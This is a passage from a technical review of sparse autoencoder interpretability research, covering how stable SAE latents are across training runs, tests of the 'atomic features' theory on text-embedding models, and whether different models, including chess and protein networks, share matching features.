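When a latent doesn't reappear in a second run, the network may still have something at that place. The two runs could have described the same region of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent i in one run, they estimated the probability of finding it again:

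pᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of the latents were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Another 10% were "unstable" and reappeared in at most 5%.

The directions of the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of activation space than those of the stable ones, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80%. This part was much the same from run to run. The main directions of one run's unstable latents described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

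Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation how this can happen. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. The block-sparse method described earlier tries to avoid this ambiguity by treating a whole plane as one unit.

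The simulation shows one possible cause of unstable latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them. A region with 60% of the dimensions is also very large, and two dictionaries for the same layer might share it simply because the activations vary most in those directions. One could check this by using the main directions of the raw activations as a baseline.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still received good automated descriptions. A latent that keeps reappearing is therefore more likely to reflect something the network learned, which a good description alone does not show.

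Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Pooling many runs was more effective. The researchers collected latents from separate runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most stable ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE was much more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations about as well.

But keeping only stable latents is a poor way to find rare concepts. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. If unfamiliar concepts tend to be rare, discarding unstable latents could remove many of those concepts.

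A stable latent can also be a composite. If training favours a single latent for "blue square" over separate latents for blue and square, it may produce that latent in every run. Repeated runs can therefore test whether a dictionary is unique, but not whether its latents could be split into smaller ones.

### Three predictions of the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply. According to their recovery principle, the common features should survive even when the dictionary as a whole changes. This leads to three predictions:

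1. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.
3. A large enough dictionary should recover both broad features and the narrower ones within them.

They tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using about 90 million texts and dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, so that a computer can compare texts by comparing their lists.

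To test the first prediction, they counted the directions with a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions passed for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. The test is demanding because each direction needed a match in five other dictionaries.

The share of directions that reappeared was lower for larger dictionaries. With 32,768 latents, 48.5% of the Gemini directions and 38.9% of the Nemotron directions reappeared in both of the larger dictionaries. The number of persistent directions still grew, as the theory predicts, from about 3,000 to nearly 16,000 for Gemini.

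Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. In the three largest dictionaries tested for persistence, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time. The recovery principle predicts this result, but so does the simpler explanation that an SAE is trained on more examples of common patterns and can therefore estimate their directions more accurately, whether or not they are atomic.

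For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five selections of the texts. One pair of selections, for example, split the datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest. When they compared two dictionaries, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one had a match in the other. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%.

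The results are well above this baseline, but PCA is easy to beat because its directions are often unstable. If two directions explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate both. Grouping similar texts into clusters would be a stricter baseline. For instance, texts about cheese could form a cluster in both datasets even if the network had no atomic cheese feature.

One of the five selections was the full collection, which contained the other four. The pairs without shared datasets are a better test of whether features carry over to new data.

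The third prediction is about whether broad features return after they split. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, cities by country and continent, and species by biological group. On average, single latents identified both broad and narrow categories best in the two largest dictionaries.

The clearest example comes from words that start with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on four groups of these words.

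| Dictionary size | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle dictionary size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over and the general latent seemed to be disappearing, but it reappeared at the largest size. This would be hard to explain if larger dictionaries only divided features more finely.

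### How much depends on the test

The "a" latent may have returned for another reason. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the fall and return disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

This fits their account of splitting but weakens the evidence for their most surprising prediction. The general latent may have returned when the limit on active latents rose rather than when the dictionary grew.

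The limit on active latents affects the first prediction too. At 4,096 latents, raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced the share of persistent Gemini directions from 72.6% to 58.7%. The theory requires the dictionary to use the right number of active latents, but nobody knows that number for a real network.

The similarity threshold of 0.7 is also a problem because a "blue square" latent can count as a match for "blue". If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular, an equal mixture of the two has a cosine of about 0.71 with each.

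The same is true of the composites in the atomic theory. In the theory's example, a small dictionary mixes "pet" with "cat". If those directions are perpendicular and mixed equally, the mixture matches the separate "cat" latent in a larger dictionary at a threshold of 0.7. So persistence at that threshold can't show that latents are atoms. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude equal mixtures, but some unequal ones could still pass.

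In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent still had almost the same direction as in the largest dictionary, but it was inactive on most words in "ab", "ap" and "as". Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when the latents were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. With this added requirement, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents persisted at 4,096 latents. This makes the result more convincing, although a correlation of 0.7 means that one latent explains only about half the variance of the other.

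No single threshold suits every network. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 to decide whether two GPT-2 latents overlapped but chose 0.4 for Gemma 2, after checking how well each value separated useful latents from redundant ones.

Studies also differ in what has to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports one score under the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used and a looser one, the share of latents whose decoder direction has a close match in the other run. The table compares published results for runs that differ only in their random initialization, all using a matching threshold of 0.7.

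| Study | Activations | Latents | What has to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward block | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward block | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | Decoder | 54% |
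| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | Decoder | 87% |

The favourable results don't contradict the earlier ones, because they come from smaller dictionaries and a looser rule for matching features. For Gemini, agreement between runs falls from 87% to 54% as the dictionary grows. Agreement is lowest in the large dictionaries that researchers need to find rare features.

It is also uncertain how far the results for embeddings apply to a network's internal layers. An embedding only has to summarise a text, while an internal layer also passes on information that later layers need. Peng and colleagues describe a test on the residual stream as a natural next step. For chess and protein networks, that test is more relevant than one on embeddings, because most of the dictionaries discussed here describe internal layers.

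Their simulations show roughly how strong the agreement could be if the theory were exactly right. When the data consisted of atomic features and the SAE used the right number of active latents, 94 to 96% of latents persisted on average, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Persistence in the real embeddings is well below this. Part of the gap may come from imperfect training, but the figures are also consistent with many features not being atomic.

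### Matching latents between models

Comparing two models is harder than comparing two runs, because the models' activations have different coordinates. Gemini's embeddings have 3,072 entries and Nemotron's have 4,096, so researchers can't compute a cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other. They can instead give both models the same inputs and check whether a latent from one is active at the same times as a latent from the other.

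Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for pairs of language models, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. They matched each latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then asked whether the two sets of directions had the same arrangement. One of their measures compares the distances within each model:

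similarity = rank correlation, over all pairs i and j, of ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖ with ‖d′ᵢ − d′ⱼ‖

If red, green and blue form a triangle in one model and a rotated copy of it in the other, all the distances match, so the similarity is perfect even though the coordinates differ. Comparing distances tests a weaker claim than that the models share a dictionary, since two models could arrange their latents similarly without having all the same ones.

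Lan and colleagues report that the middle layers of several pairs of models are highly similar, compared with random pairings of the same latents. But they first removed pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five most activating tokens. These filters remove bad matches, but they also select the latents that are easiest to recognise, which makes a random pairing easy to beat. Several of the models were also closely related, and the two Pythia models were trained on the same text.

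Peng and colleagues compared individual latents in the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries and found about 11,000 one-to-one matches with a correlation of at least 0.7. Some of the matched latents were quite specific, such as those for mechanical bearings, half-angle identities in trigonometry, and milkvetch (a group of plants).

So many specific matches can't be accidental. But they make up only about 8% of each dictionary's 131,072 latents. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the number to 27,000, or about 21%. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the search compared only the most promising candidates for each latent.

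The low share doesn't necessarily mean that the models have different features, because two dictionaries for the same model may also disagree at 131,072 latents. The published comparison of random starts stops at 32,768, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between Gemini and Nemotron comes from the models and how much from the training of the dictionaries.

### Shared features or shared text

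In 2024, Huh and co-workers proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Lan and colleagues summarise as the claim that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest a version for atomic features. Two models f and f′ would have different directions but the same feature strengths z:

f(x) = Az(x) and f′(x) = A′z(x)

They call these shared features "platonic atoms" and suggest that larger models may learn more of them. As an analogy, they note that nearly all human languages have words for concepts such as river, red and five. They suggest that people and AI systems are both under pressure towards shared concepts, which could explain this overlap too.

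The analogy is suggestive, but people also share bodies, needs and surroundings, which could explain why they need similar words even without a general pressure towards the same concepts.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that either has a unique dictionary. Two networks without unique dictionaries could still produce matching latents, because the inputs contain obvious groups that any SAE would find.

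This is a serious concern for text. Gemini and Nemotron both learned from human writing, and Peng and colleagues trained both dictionaries on almost the same collection of texts. If that collection contains many passages about milkvetch, a latent for milkvetch may reflect the collection more than the networks. A simple control would be to train a dictionary on word counts for the same texts. If its latents matched the two models' latents about as often as the models' latents matched each other, the agreement would be weak evidence about how the models represent concepts.

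As another example, Lan and colleagues mention that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all arrange the months in a circle. This might reflect a general way of representing cycles, but January follows December in every large collection of human text, so the models could hardly have learned anything else.

Chess engines trained by self-play could help separate these explanations. Two such engines share the rules of chess but no human text or games, so matching latents would have to come from the game or from the training method. Some matches would still be trivial, because both engines receive the piece positions as input and a latent for "knight on f3" could appear even in a network with random weights. The interesting matches would be those that disappear when an untrained copy replaces one of the engines.

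Adding a third network, Maia-3, which was trained to imitate people, would make the test more informative. If the two self-play engines shared a latent that Maia-3 lacked, that latent would be a good candidate for a chess concept that people don't use. It would still have to pass the tests for unnamed features described earlier, because similar training could produce the same artefact in both engines.

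When two protein models agree, human language can't be the cause, because they learn from sequences that evolution produced. Shared data could still explain the agreement, since the models often learn from overlapping collections of sequences. To test this, one could train two models on different protein families and compare them on a third set. One could also compare a model trained only on sequences with one trained only on structures. If both had a latent for the same unnamed pattern, the pattern would be less likely to be a quirk of either kind of data.

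Existing results cover only parts of such a test. McGrath and colleagues found that human chess concepts developed in much the same way in two training runs of AlphaZero. Neither run learned from human games, but the researchers probed only for concepts that people already had, so the result doesn't show whether the runs agree on unfamiliar ones. The links shared by Geneformer and scGPT include processes that the researcher did not choose in advance, but both models learned from human cells.

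*PhysSAE* (2026) tests repeatability in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations and are not trained on text or biological data. It trains three SAEs with different random starts on each network. After the SAEs' features were matched one to one, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.35, but a measure of where the causal effects were concentrated stayed stable between separately trained networks.

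*PhysSAE* interprets the low similarity as a sign that the dictionaries are different but equally valid. The result doesn't establish this, because all three could also be poor approximations to a single correct dictionary, as the SAE in the Sparse Transformer was. The result does suggest that the complexity of human language is not the only cause of unstable dictionaries.
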